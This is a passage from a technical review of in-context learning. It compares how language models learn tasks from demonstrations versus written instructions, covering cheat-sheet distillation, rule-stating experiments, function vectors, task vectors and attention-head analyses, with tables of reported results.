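More recent models can write much longer instructions. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (Honda, Murakami and Zhang, 2025), GPT-4.1 read 100 or 150 demonstrations of a reasoning task, each with an explanation of its answer, and condensed them into a short "cheat sheet". It then answered new questions using the cheat sheet in place of the full set of demonstrations. The table gives averages over eight tasks.

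| Prompt | Accuracy | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 demonstrations | 87.1% | 2,334 |
| 100 or 150 demonstrations | 91.0% | 42,461 |
| Cheat sheet | 90.0% | 2,036 |

The cheat sheet kept about three-quarters of the benefit of the extra demonstrations with about a twentieth of the tokens. It also worked with another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on most of the tasks.

The summary didn't replace all the demonstrations, since two stayed in the prompt to show the answer format. Honda and colleagues also chose the eight tasks because a large set of demonstrations beat a small one on them by more than a percentage point. That makes sense for testing a summary, but the result doesn't cover tasks where extra demonstrations add little.

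One of the eight tasks was to say what a pronoun refers to, or to answer "ambiguous" if the sentence doesn't settle it. The cheat sheet included advice to use common sense, so the model interpreted "their office" as the director's office, on the grounds that people usually go to the director for a meeting, when the correct answer was "ambiguous". When the researchers removed the misleading advice and told the model not to use world knowledge, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%. They suspect that models have difficulty inducing a rule that overrides common sense, which in Bayesian terms would have a low prior. The written summary also made the fault easier to find than it would have been in a list of 150 examples.

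*Prompt-MII* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to write instructions from examples. Across 90 classification datasets, instructions that a Llama model wrote from 20 examples for each dataset gave an average F1 score of 0.433 (F1 accounts for both false positives and false negatives, and 1 is perfect). Prompts with 100 demonstrations gave 0.430 and were almost 13 times as long.

### Good predictions, badly stated rules

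Despite these successes, the study of 48 artificial concepts by Liu and colleagues suggests that models do not usually know what the demonstrations have taught them. Each item has seven or eight attributes, and a rule about at most four of them decides whether the item "helps" or "hurts". An AND rule requires every condition to hold, an OR rule requires at least one, and a threshold rule requires a minimum number, such as two out of three. The prompt tells the model which type of rule applies. An exhaustive search showed that 100 demonstrations were enough to exclude every rule except the true one for 47 of the 48 concepts, and 200 were enough for all 48.

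In one prompt, the models predicted labels for new items directly from the demonstrations. In another, they stated the rule, which the researchers then applied to the same items. Half of the items were positive, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the range of scores across four models. The last column gives scores when the models received the true rule in plain language instead of demonstrations.

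| Type of rule | Direct prediction | Model's stated rule | Attributes listed | True rule supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 72–83% | 52–63% | 7.2–7.5 | 87–100% |
| OR | 69–80% | 50–51% | 6.9–7.5 | 92–99% |
| Threshold | 67–73% | 51–53% | 6.6–7.5 | 76–81% |

No model ever listed exactly the right attributes. The models named nearly all the attributes, although their instructions were to list only those that mattered. Applying a model's stated rule gave the wrong label for 32–39% of the items that the model had labelled correctly from the demonstrations.

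Adding attributes sounds like a minor fault, but it can ruin a rule. Suppose a model states an OR rule correctly and then adds four irrelevant attributes, each satisfied by two of its three levels. A negative item now stays negative only if it fails all four extra conditions, which happens once in 81 cases. The rule calls almost everything positive and scores about 51%. A stated rule that does no better than guessing may therefore still contain the correct conditions. (In this study, the models usually got the levels wrong for OR rules as well.)

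The pattern also appeared with real data. On a standard dataset for classifying mushrooms, Qwen2.5-72B predicted 96% of labels correctly from demonstrations, but the rule it stated was correct for only 67%.

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and they stated the rules without reasoning first. Asking them to reason briefly, or to criticise and revise their first attempt, didn't consistently help. These results are weaker evidence about models trained to reason at length, which came much closer to ideal inference in experiments by Filbry and colleagues.

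### Supplying parts of the rule

To find out what the models were missing, Liu and colleagues kept the demonstrations and added parts of the true rule. The table shows how often the four models then stated a rule equivalent to the true one, again as a range.

| Information supplied | AND | OR | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–6% | 0% | 0% |
| Relevant attributes | 19–84% | 0% | 0% |
| Levels, without the attributes | 0–6% | 0–9% | 0% |
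| Attributes and their levels | 97–100% | 81–100% | 0–100% |
| Attributes, levels and threshold | – | – | 81–100% |

For AND and OR rules, the attributes and their levels are the whole rule, so the models only had to copy it out, which makes the jump in the fourth row less impressive. The second row is more revealing in that knowing which attributes mattered helped a lot with AND rules, but for the other types the models still couldn't work out the rest of the rule from 100 or more examples.

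The researchers then added one wrong level to each condition they supplied. The share of correct rules fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and rule type, even though the demonstrations still contradicted the wrong level. For OR rules, no model got more than 38% right. The models seem to have used the written hint without checking it against the demonstrations. When a statement and demonstrations conflict, the demonstrations may therefore have little influence on the rule a model writes down, even if they influence its predictions a good deal.

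Training can close the gap between applying a rule and stating it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 3,000 threshold rules and tested it on new ones. When they trained it only to state rules, the share of rules it stated correctly rose from 0% to 96%, but the accuracy of its direct predictions fell from 64% to chance. When they trained it on both tasks, it correctly stated 97% of the rules and predicted 98% of the labels. Both abilities carried over to AND and OR rules, which the training had not included.

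The model trained only to state rules could write down the correct rule but could not label an item. The training may have disrupted its ability to give a one-word answer. Either way, being able to state a rule doesn't guarantee that the model will use it to predict.

### Did the model infer a rule at all?

When a model predicts well but states the rule badly, it may have inferred the rule without being able to report it, or it may have predicted without using a rule, for example by copying the labels of similar items.

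Liu and colleagues' results suggest that their models predicted labels without inferring the rule. In all 12 combinations of model and rule type, the model labelled items more accurately when given the true rule in plain language than when given the demonstrations. If it had inferred the rule from the demonstrations, being given the rule should have made little difference. Accuracy of 67–83% is better than guessing but rather low for a model that has the right rule.

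Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *MIRAGE*, argue more generally that models are poor at reasoning from rules. In their tasks, a model has to infer a rule that transforms short lists of digits. For example, if the rule is to replace each of the first two numbers with the sum of the last two, [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. After five examples with three-number lists, Claude 3.5 stated the rule correctly 44% of the time and transformed a new list correctly 79% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy on new lists fell from 76% to 56% when it had to state a rule first and then apply it.

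Li and colleagues also added examples one at a time and found that models usually gave the correct answer to a test case before they could state the correct rule. They take this as evidence that the answer doesn't depend on a rule. But an ideal reasoner would often do the same, because several rules can fit the examples and still agree on the answer to a test case. Liu and colleagues calculated that, for 82% of test items in their concepts, the demonstrations left only one possible label before they had ruled out every wrong rule.

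A more convincing experiment varied how close the examples were to the test case. Given five examples, each a list of five numbers, GPT-4o was right 66% of the time when the examples were random. Accuracy rose to 84% when every number in the examples was within 1 of its counterpart in the test case, and fell to 49% when every number was further away. If a model has worked out the rule, distance shouldn't matter much, especially since similar examples tend to reveal less about the rule. These models were adapting answers from nearby examples, at least in part.

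A model can sometimes state the rules of a task better than it can predict answers from the examples. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 proposed rules, a separate program checked them against the examples, and GPT-4 revised them. One set of tasks, MiniSCAN, required translating made-up commands into sequences of outputs after only 14 examples. When GPT-4 answered directly, it got 62% of the individual items right but never solved every item in a task. When the program applied GPT-4's rules, it solved over 80% of the tasks completely. When GPT-4 applied the same rules itself, it solved almost none completely.

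So a round trip can fail even when the statement is good, because the model can't apply it. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4's partial success when answering directly shows that it got some answers without the expected rule. That is possible, but applying the right rule carelessly would produce much the same results. For example, if a task had ten items and GPT-4 got each one right with an independent probability of 62%, it would get all ten right in fewer than one task in a hundred.

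A model may also spread its probability over several rules. Suppose it gives one rule a posterior probability of 0.4 and two others 0.3 each, and on some query the first rule gives A while the others give B. If it averages over the rules, it will answer B with a probability of 0.6. If we ask for the rule, its best answer is the first. The stated rule then conflicts with the model's prediction, even though the model has correctly reported its most probable rule. An ideal reasoner can't have this conflict once the demonstrations leave only one rule, but a real model that hasn't fully used them could.

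### How to tell the difference

Researchers can look for an inferred rule by varying how much of it the demonstrations reveal. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) did this with a text adventure in which the player has to work out rules such as which weapon defeats a guardian with certain traits. They gave GPT-5.4-mini and the open model GPT-OSS-120B from zero relevant demonstrations to twice the minimum needed to determine the rule. In several of the eight tasks, performance rose until the demonstrations were just sufficient and then levelled off, as we would expect if the models had inferred the rule.

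In another task, one of the guardian's traits determined whether the other trait controlled the weapon's size or its colour. The models' performance peaked while the demonstrations were still incomplete, then declined. It closely followed the success rate of a player who picks at random from the weapons in the demonstrations, so the models were probably copying. The same model can therefore infer a rule in one task and copy in another. Across six models, those that stated the rule better tended to play more efficiently, but the correlation was only 0.54, compared with 0.85 among seven human players.

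Numerical tasks raise the same difficulty. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) describes trials in which a model's predictions for new points rose roughly in a straight line, while the model's output described the shape of the relationship as unclear. The model may have inferred a line it couldn't describe, or it may have estimated each value from the points on either side. Asking for predictions far outside the range of the examples would help distinguish these explanations.

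Output probabilities would allow a finer test. We could change an attribute that the true rule ignores in one of Liu and colleagues' items. A model that has inferred the rule should give nearly the same probabilities, while one that relies on similar items should give different ones. The test would also show whether a model that states the wrong rule is accurately describing how it predicts. If it lists seven attributes and changing any of them shifts its probabilities, the list describes its behaviour fairly well, even though the rule is wrong for the task.

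Some of the mismatches between answers and intended rules seem to be of this kind. In Beger and colleagues' coloured-grid puzzles, o3 gave a wrong or unintended rule with about 27% of its correct answers to the text versions. For people, the figure was about 7%, although the researchers couldn't classify roughly a fifth of the rules people gave. Yet in over 90% of the cases they examined, a model's answer, right or wrong, agreed with the rule it had stated. The models could apparently state the rule they were following, but it was sometimes not the one the puzzle's designers intended. Agreement is easier to achieve here than in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because the models gave the rule and the grid in a single reply.

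### Equal accuracy after the round trip

Even after a successful round trip, the output distributions may still differ. In Honda and colleagues' experiment, the model got 9% of questions wrong with the full set of demonstrations and 10% wrong with the cheat sheet. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, the answers could differ on only 1% of questions. If the errors didn't overlap at all, the answers would differ on 19%. *Prompt-MII* found signs of such differences. Its instructions and the longer list of demonstrations had almost the same average score, but each did better on about half of the datasets.

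Stating a task can also remove uncertainty that the demonstrations left. In the earlier Bayesian example, one demonstration gave the capital task a probability of 0.75, and an instruction gave it 0.95. If the model reads that demonstration and writes "Name the capital", it has correctly stated the most likely task, and Ottawa remains the top answer for Canada. But the output distribution under the instruction still differs from the one under the demonstration by 0.20 in total variation.

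Testing whether the round trip preserves the output distribution would require several instructions generated from the same demonstrations, since the model may word the task differently each time. For each instruction, one would measure the distance between the model's output distributions given the instruction and given the demonstrations, then compare it with the distance between its distributions given two different sets of demonstrations. Any examples kept to show the format, like the two in Honda and colleagues' prompts, would have to appear in both the instruction prompt and the demonstration prompt.

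## Do demonstrations and instructions work through the same parts of the model?

Researchers trace how a model reaches an answer internally by recording the activity of its parts and changing some of that activity while the model runs. They cannot learn this from the model's output probabilities or from its own description of the task.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

For each token in the prompt, a model keeps a vector, often a list of several thousand numbers, and updates it layer by layer. If hₗ is the vector at the final token after layer l, then

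hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ.

Here aₗⱼ is the output of attention head j in layer l, and mₗ is the output of a component that works on one position at a time. Each layer adds to the running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into its output distribution.

Only attention heads move information between positions, so information from the demonstrations or the instruction must pass through them to reach the final token. But the outputs of different heads can add up to nearly the same vector in the residual stream, so two prompts could have nearly the same effect there while using different heads.

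To test whether an attention head helps the model name capitals, researchers change the head's output during a run and measure the effect on the answer. This causal intervention is needed because a head can be active during a task without contributing to it. The usual method, activation patching, replaces the head's output with one recorded on a different prompt.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used patching to find the heads that carry information about a demonstrated task. Their method has four steps:

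1. *Average.* Run the model on many prompts with correct demonstrations of one task, keeping only prompts that it answers correctly. Average each head's output at the final token, which removes most of what is specific to any one query.
2. *Insert.* Shuffle the labels in the demonstrations, so that Japan might go with Paris. Run the model on this prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1.
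3. *Score.* Subtract the right answer's probability without the replacement from its probability with it. If "Cairo" rises from 2% to 5%, the head scores 0.03. Average the scores over prompts and tasks.
4. *Sum.* Take the highest-scoring heads and add up their average outputs for the task. The total is the task's function vector.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 448 heads, they built the function vector from the top ten heads. They then gave the model a query with no demonstrations or instruction and added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and in Llama 2 70B from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the model could answer with ten demonstrations. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", the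 antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the opposite of x from 0.3% to 67.7%.

Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, so the vector seems to start a computation that later layers carry out. A function vector resembles an instruction in that it gets the model to do a task without containing any particular answer. However, the scores in step 3 measure only the probability of the right answer, not the rest of the output distribution.

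*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) used the whole residual stream at one position instead of selecting heads. The researchers ran the model on demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and recorded the vector at the arrow in a middle layer. They then inserted this task vector at the arrow in a prompt with only the real query. Across 18 simple tasks, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary demonstrations, compared with 10–20% for the query alone.

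The task vector could also override the demonstrations. When the prompt showed how to give the next letter of the alphabet but the inserted vector came from a capitalisation task, 77% of the answers were correct for capitalisation. When Hendel and colleagues translated the vectors into words, some of the top-ranked ones described the task. For the countries-and-capitals task, these included "capital" and "cities", neither of which appeared in the prompt.

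This suggests an implicit instruction, but there are other interpretations. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* conjectures that a task vector is a weighted combination of the demonstrations and acts like a single representative one. Such a vector would be a compressed example rather than an instruction, even though it can replace the demonstrations. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) adds that some function-vector heads work against the right answer, and that the same head can help with one task and hinder another. So even if demonstrations and instructions use the same head, it may not do the same job for both.

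### Function vectors from instructions

Davidson and colleagues extended the method to instructions. Averaging is straightforward, since one can run the model on instructions instead of demonstrations. The difficulty is step 2, because an instruction has no labels to shuffle. They needed texts that were like the instruction in length and in probability under the model but gave no information about the task, and they tried three kinds:

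- *Random tokens*, which they sampled so that each was about as probable as the corresponding token of the instruction. For "Create an opposing term", one result was "Success bearings line example".
- *Real text* from Wikipedia, such as "Based in Toledo ,".
- *Instructions for other tasks*, such as "Provide the plural version".

The choice made little difference to which heads scored highest, so Davidson and colleagues averaged the scores over all three. They tested 50 tasks, most with one-word answers, on 12 models with 1 to 8 billion weights. In the best models, adding the instruction function vector raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. A real instruction worked better, giving 85% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They were surprised that the vector worked at all, because an instruction can be worded in many ways and they had expected its representation to be spread over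 too many heads.

They then compared the 20 top-scoring heads for instructions with the 20 for demonstrations. The two sets shared seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B, and the counts were the same in the post-trained versions. The sets are therefore mostly distinct, but they overlap 10 to 12 times as much as random sets would. Two random sets of 20 would share 0.6 heads on average in the 3B model, which has 672 heads, and 0.4 in the 8B model, which has 1,024.

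Counting only the top 20 heads may also understate the overlap. In the four main models, the top heads for demonstrations had average scores two to five times as high as the top heads for instructions, which suggests that more heads contribute when the task comes from an instruction. When many heads have similar scores, small differences determine which ones reach the top 20.

The leading heads were mostly different for demonstrations and instructions, but this difference did not show up in accuracy. Averaged over the tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 84.6% of the time with ten demonstrations and 85.1% with instructions.

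Davidson and colleagues also added both vectors at once. This worked better than adding either alone in every model except the base Llama-3.1-8B, as one would expect if the vectors contained different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit must come from pushing harder in the same direction. The experiment doesn't show how large that part is.

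### Swapping heads and activations

Building a function vector requires choosing which attention heads to use and which prompts to record them on. Davidson and colleagues took the heads that mattered most for instructions and recorded them on demonstrations, then did the reverse. Both kinds of mixed vector did worse than vectors whose heads and prompts matched, but instruction heads recorded on demonstrations usually did better than demonstration heads recorded on instructions. They concluded that the heads used for instructions play a minor role in learning from demonstrations, while the heads used for demonstrations are less useful for instructions.

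The average scores of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show the same pattern. The table shows how many percentage points replacing a single head's output adds to the right answer's probability.

| Heads | Tested on demonstrations | Tested on instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 for demonstrations | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Top 20 for instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Median of all heads | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |

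Instruction heads gain 0.37 points on demonstrations, about twice what demonstration heads gain on instructions. As the last row shows, this isn't because heads in general score higher on demonstrations.

But the best heads score higher on demonstrations than on instructions, so each result needs to be compared with the best heads' score on the same kind of prompt. The instruction heads achieve 25% of that score on demonstrations, and the demonstration heads achieve 28% of it on instructions. In the other three main models, the figures are 16–23% and 33–50%, so by this measure the demonstration heads are more useful on the other kind of prompt. The difference in accuracy between the mixed vectors is similarly hard to interpret, because recordings made on demonstrations may contain a stronger task signal regardless of which heads are used. The swap shows that the two sets of heads aren't interchangeable,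 but it is weaker evidence that one mechanism is more basic than the other.

### Reading the instruction before the query

All these scores come from the final token of the prompt. If the model represents an instruction earlier in the prompt, the method measures only the information that reaches the final token. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked at the last token of the instruction itself, usually a full stop, which the model processes before the query.

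Bigoulaeva and colleagues used pairs of tasks with the same queries, such as giving an animal's typical colour or saying whether it can fly. They recorded the residual stream at the full stop after the instruction and inserted it into a prompt that contained only a filler token and the query. The right answer moved up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model had therefore compressed the instruction into what they call an instruction vector before it processed the animal's name.

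One instruction read, "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." The token with the most influential paths to the answer was the first full stop, by which point the instruction has specified the task but not the answer format.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from various positions in prompts with several demonstrations. The effective ones came mostly from the colons, where the model is about to produce an answer. So the model may form a usable representation of a demonstrated task only when it needs one, but represent an instruction as soon as it has read it. But the two studies used different methods, and neither ran its test on both kinds of prompt.

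Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that inserting instruction vectors from two layers at once often helped more than the sum of their separate effects. For example, layers 3 and 7 did little individually for the question about flying but helped considerably together. An answer's rank can jump suddenly as its score rises, which might produce this effect by itself, but they also found the effect in the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities.

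This matters for Davidson and colleagues' comparison because they replaced one head at a time. Two heads might each raise the probability of "Cairo" by 1 point alone but raise it by 20 points together. Testing them separately would make both look unimportant. If instructions depend on such combinations more than demonstrations do, single-head scores would make instructions look more diffuse than they are and could miss heads that both kinds of prompt use. This is only a possibility so far, because Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested combinations of whole layers, not heads.

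In models with 1 billion weights, they also traced which attention heads lay on the most influential paths from the instruction to the answer. For most of the instructions, the active heads were nearly the same in the first layers and differed more in later ones. They think a common mechanism processes the instruction and produces a vector, which determines which parts of the model carry the instruction out.

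### The effect of post-training

Function vectors from instructions were generally more effective when they came from post-trained models. Davidson and colleagues compared four versions of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, each released after a different stage of training. Instruction vectors became more effective after training on example responses and again after training on human preferences, but a final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference. Vectors from demonstrations already worked in the base model.

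Post-training doesn't seem to make the two mechanisms overlap more. In both main Llama models, the number of shared heads was the same before and after post-training, and so was the similarity of those heads' outputs under demonstrations and instructions. But the instruction-only heads were several layers deeper than the demonstration heads before post-training and at about the same depth afterward.

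A base model can also respond to an instruction vector that it doesn't produce well itself. When Davidson and colleagues took the vector from a post-trained model and added it to the corresponding base model, three base models came close to the accuracy of their post-trained versions. The smaller Llama-3.2 models didn't improve or became slightly less accurate. The base models that improved must already have had the components needed to carry out the task when given the vector.

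Bigoulaeva and colleagues similarly found that a simple linear classifier could tell from the instruction vector which of their tasks an instruction described, with over 98% accuracy in both base and post-trained models. They conclude that base models represent the instruction but that post-training is needed for this representation to select the right computation.

That conclusion may be too strong, at least for simple tasks. In Davidson and colleagues' results without any intervention, some base models follow instructions very well. The instruction accuracies are averages over the five best wordings for each model and task.

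| Model | Ten demonstrations | Instruction | Query only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 74.0% | 58.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, post-trained | 80.4% | 77.2% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 82.1% | 76.7% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 84.6% | 85.1% | 7.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B, base | 72.9% | 82.4% | 16.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B, post-trained | 77.4% | 83.6% | 14.7% |

Post-training raised Llama 2's accuracy with instructions by 19 points, but OLMo-2's by only about 1. The base version of OLMo-2 did better with instructions than with demonstrations, yet its instruction function vectors were clearly weaker than those of its post-trained versions. Post-training may therefore have changed how OLMo-2 processes instructions, for example by relying on fewer attention heads, without much changing how often it follows them.

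### Vectors that depend on the format

Two function vectors can differ for reasons that have little to do with instructions. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared function vectors from demonstrations of the same relation, such as antonyms, in different formats. Some demonstrations were open-ended, giving a word and its opposite in English or another language, and others were multiple-choice questions. The vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice demonstrations were nearly orthogonal, even though the relation was the same.

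If two sets of demonstrations in different formats can produce unrelated vectors, a difference between the vectors from demonstrations and from an instruction doesn't show that the model represents the task differently. The difference might reflect only the change of format, which is the same problem as the noise floor for output probabilities. The result about heads is more robust. When Opiełka and colleagues recorded heads on one format and patched them into another, the same function-vector heads ranked highest. Changing the format of the demonstrations therefore altered what these heads produced, but not which heads ranked highest. Davidson and colleagues found that different heads mattered when an instruction replaced the demonstrations.

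Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads that represent the relation regardless of format. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and checked whether the outputs were more alike when the prompts shared a relation. They call the summed outputs of the best heads a concept vector. These heads were almost entirely different from the earlier heads, with an overlap of between zero and four among the top 20 of each type in the four models tested.

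They added both types of vector to a prompt that mixed antonym examples with English-to-French translation examples and ended with "salty". Without a vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French word "salé" and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token gained the most probability when they added a vector for antonyms.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
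|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French word pairs | "su", as in "sucré", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector encoded the language and layout of its source as well as the relation. Concept vectors from two formats also had more consistent effects on the whole next-token distribution than function vectors did, with lower KL divergence between the two resulting distributions.

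Concept vectors were more consistent, but they usually had smaller effects and did very little on bare queries. The model has a representation of "opposite" that is largely independent of format, but the heads that produce it don't seem to be the ones that mainly drive the model's answers. The study used demonstrations in all its prompts, so it doesn't show whether an instruction to give the opposite would produce the same concept vector.

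### Heads that name the task

Yang and colleagues come closer to answering that. They found that the heads whose outputs translate into words such as "cities" or "opposite", which instructions and demonstrations largely share, also affect the answers. They averaged these heads' outputs over prompts of each kind and inserted the averages while the model processed a bare query such as "Japan:". Averages from instructions and from demonstrations raised accuracy by similar amounts. Averages from a related task, naming a country's currency, didn't, even though that task used some of the same heads.

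This is the most direct evidence for a shared mechanism, because recordings from an instruction and from demonstrations had similar effects in the same place. However, the heads account for only part of the behaviour, since activating them recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task.

Prompts that led to correct answers also activated these heads more strongly than prompts that failed, and strengthening the heads fixed some of the failures. In 14 of 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number or strength of active heads as demonstrations were added. An ambiguous demonstration had the opposite effect. When a prompt paired Siri with Apple and the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, the model answered "America" for the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, instead of its maker, Dodge. Ambiguous pairs like Hwasong-6 and North Korea weakened the heads for naming a product's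 maker and strengthened those for naming its country. This is roughly how a Bayesian model would respond to mixed evidence for two tasks.

The definition of a task-naming head is generous. A head qualifies if a matching word is among the top ten in at least 10% of the prompts for a task. The printed instructions are also mostly unfinished sentences that already contain the matching word, so a head could qualify by copying it, as with "city" in "The capital city of Japan is". Copying can't explain why heads qualify on demonstrations, where the word doesn't appear, or why the two kinds of recording have similar effects.

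### Comparing whole hidden states

Some studies compare the state that the heads jointly produce, rather than the individual heads. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) did this with models that accept both text and images. They extracted task vectors from text examples, image examples and instructions for six tasks, such as naming a country's capital or an animal's young. They then inserted these vectors into prompts that contained only a new image.

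Luo and colleagues found that in Idefics2, the best of their three models, a vector from an instruction worked about as well as one from five text examples. The average of the two vectors did 18% better than the vector from examples alone. Like the result of adding two function vectors, this suggests that the two vectors represent the same task but aren't identical. Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction defines the task with less bias from particular examples, while the examples clarify the output format.

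Their models could also form a task vector without using it. When text examples appeared in the prompt before an image, Idefics2 was right only 18% of the time and often described the image or repeated the input. Inserting the vector from the same examples directly raised accuracy to 51%. A detector might therefore find the right task represented in a model that then fails to perform it.

In *Exploring the Relationship Between In-Context Learning and Instruction Tuning*, Duan, Tang and colleagues (2023) compared giving a model a demonstration in the prompt with instruction tuning, which changes the model's weights by training on instructions with example answers. They gave the base model LLaMA-2 7B an instruction and a film review to classify in three conditions: with nothing else, with one demonstration in the prompt, and after tuning the model on that demonstration. They then compared the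 final hidden states, the vectors from which the model computes its output distribution. The states from the second and third conditions had a similarity of about 0.9, while the state from the first was almost unrelated to either. They concluded that in-context learning is "implicit" instruction tuning.

This claim is worded like the implicit-instruction hypothesis but differs from it, because it compares two ways of using a demonstration and every prompt contained the instruction. The comparison closest to this section's question is between the instruction alone and the instruction with a demonstration. In the 7B model, the states for those two prompts had almost nothing in common. In the 13B model, all three states were similar, perhaps because the larger model could already do the task with the instruction alone.

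It's also unclear how much of the similarity has to do with the task. The similarity stayed high when the demonstration was an English-to-Czech translation and the model still had to classify a review. Reversing the demonstration's label lowered it only slightly. The demonstration and the tuning may both have taught the model mainly to respond with a short answer instead of continuing the text in some other way.

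The similarity between demonstrations and tuning was lower in the middle layers and rose towards the output. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues found that in the few heads used for both demonstrations and instructions, the outputs were more alike in later layers.

### How shared and distinct findings can both hold

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things. As a simplified example, suppose that one direction in the residual stream stands for "capital city" and three heads can add to it:

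| Head | After demonstrations | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

If we list the two most important heads for each prompt, we get A and B for demonstrations and B and C for the instruction, so only half of each list is shared. If we count every head that adds at least 1, all three are shared. If we compare only the totals, the prompts are identical. Davidson and colleagues used the first method, Yang and colleagues something like the second, and Luo and colleagues the third, so a single model could produce all three results.

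The totals in real models aren't identical. If they were, combining two vectors would only strengthen one of them. But the example fits a plausible division of labour. To work out the task, the model has to compare inputs with outputs when it is given demonstrations and interpret a sentence when it is given an instruction, so it would be surprising if the same heads did both. Once the task is clear, retrieving "Cairo" needn't depend on how the model identified the task. Yang and colleagues found that the two kinds of prompt share the heads that retrieve the answer.

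This is compatible with a weaker version of the shared-mechanism claim, in which the model processes demonstrations and instructions through partly separate components but reaches similar internal states. The evidence for convergence comes from short, simple tasks that can be named in a word or two. There may be no comparable attention heads for a task such as rewriting a report in a company's house style. On the other hand, Davidson and colleagues caution that a different method might find a common representation where theirs didn't.

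### How the parts of a prompt combine

If demonstrations and an instruction converge on one representation, each should contribute to it in a way that we can measure. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, did this for demonstrations alone. They blocked attention so that the final token could receive information from only one demonstration and the query, and recorded the function vector. After repeating this for every demonstration, they tried to reconstruct the vector for the full prompt as a weighted sum:

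v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

In Gemma 2 2B, the weighted sum and the real vector had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction, even though the weights depended only on each demonstration's position. Adding the weighted sum to bare queries also recovered most of the real vector's effect.

If this sum works like the Bayesian one for the log-odds, clear demonstrations should count for more than ambiguous ones. Wang and colleagues tested this with prompts in which two-thirds of the demonstrations fitted more than one rule. In a capitalisation task, for example, a word already in capitals also fits the rule "copy the input". The function-vector heads attended more to the unambiguous demonstrations, and this effect was stronger when information could pass between demonstrations. How much one demonstration contributes therefore depends on the others, which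 the simplest additive theory does not allow for.

An instruction might add one more vector to the sum, or it might change the weights on the demonstrations. Adding two function vectors at once gave results compatible with the first possibility, but it didn't test the second because the researchers recorded the vectors on separate prompts.

There is some evidence that demonstrations change how a model represents the rest of the prompt. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, assigned fruits to the points of a grid, showed models a random walk from fruit to neighbouring fruit, and asked them to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. The walk alone doesn't determine which direction counts as right, so the "instruction" consisted of pairs of fruits two steps apart. Each demonstration was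 a complete solved problem with the fruits in different places.

The models did poorly without demonstrations and better with them. But a classifier trained on the internal states recovered the grid's layout equally well in both cases, so the models represented the grid even without demonstrations. The demonstrations moved this representation into directions in the hidden state nearly orthogonal to the original ones. Erasing the representation damaged predictions more when there were demonstrations, which suggests that the models relied on it more.

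The pairs of fruits are closer to demonstrations than to a written instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that demonstrations move the representation of a sentence. But a classifier trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them, although the information was present in both. A detector meant to recognise a task from either demonstrations or a written instruction could have the same difficulty.
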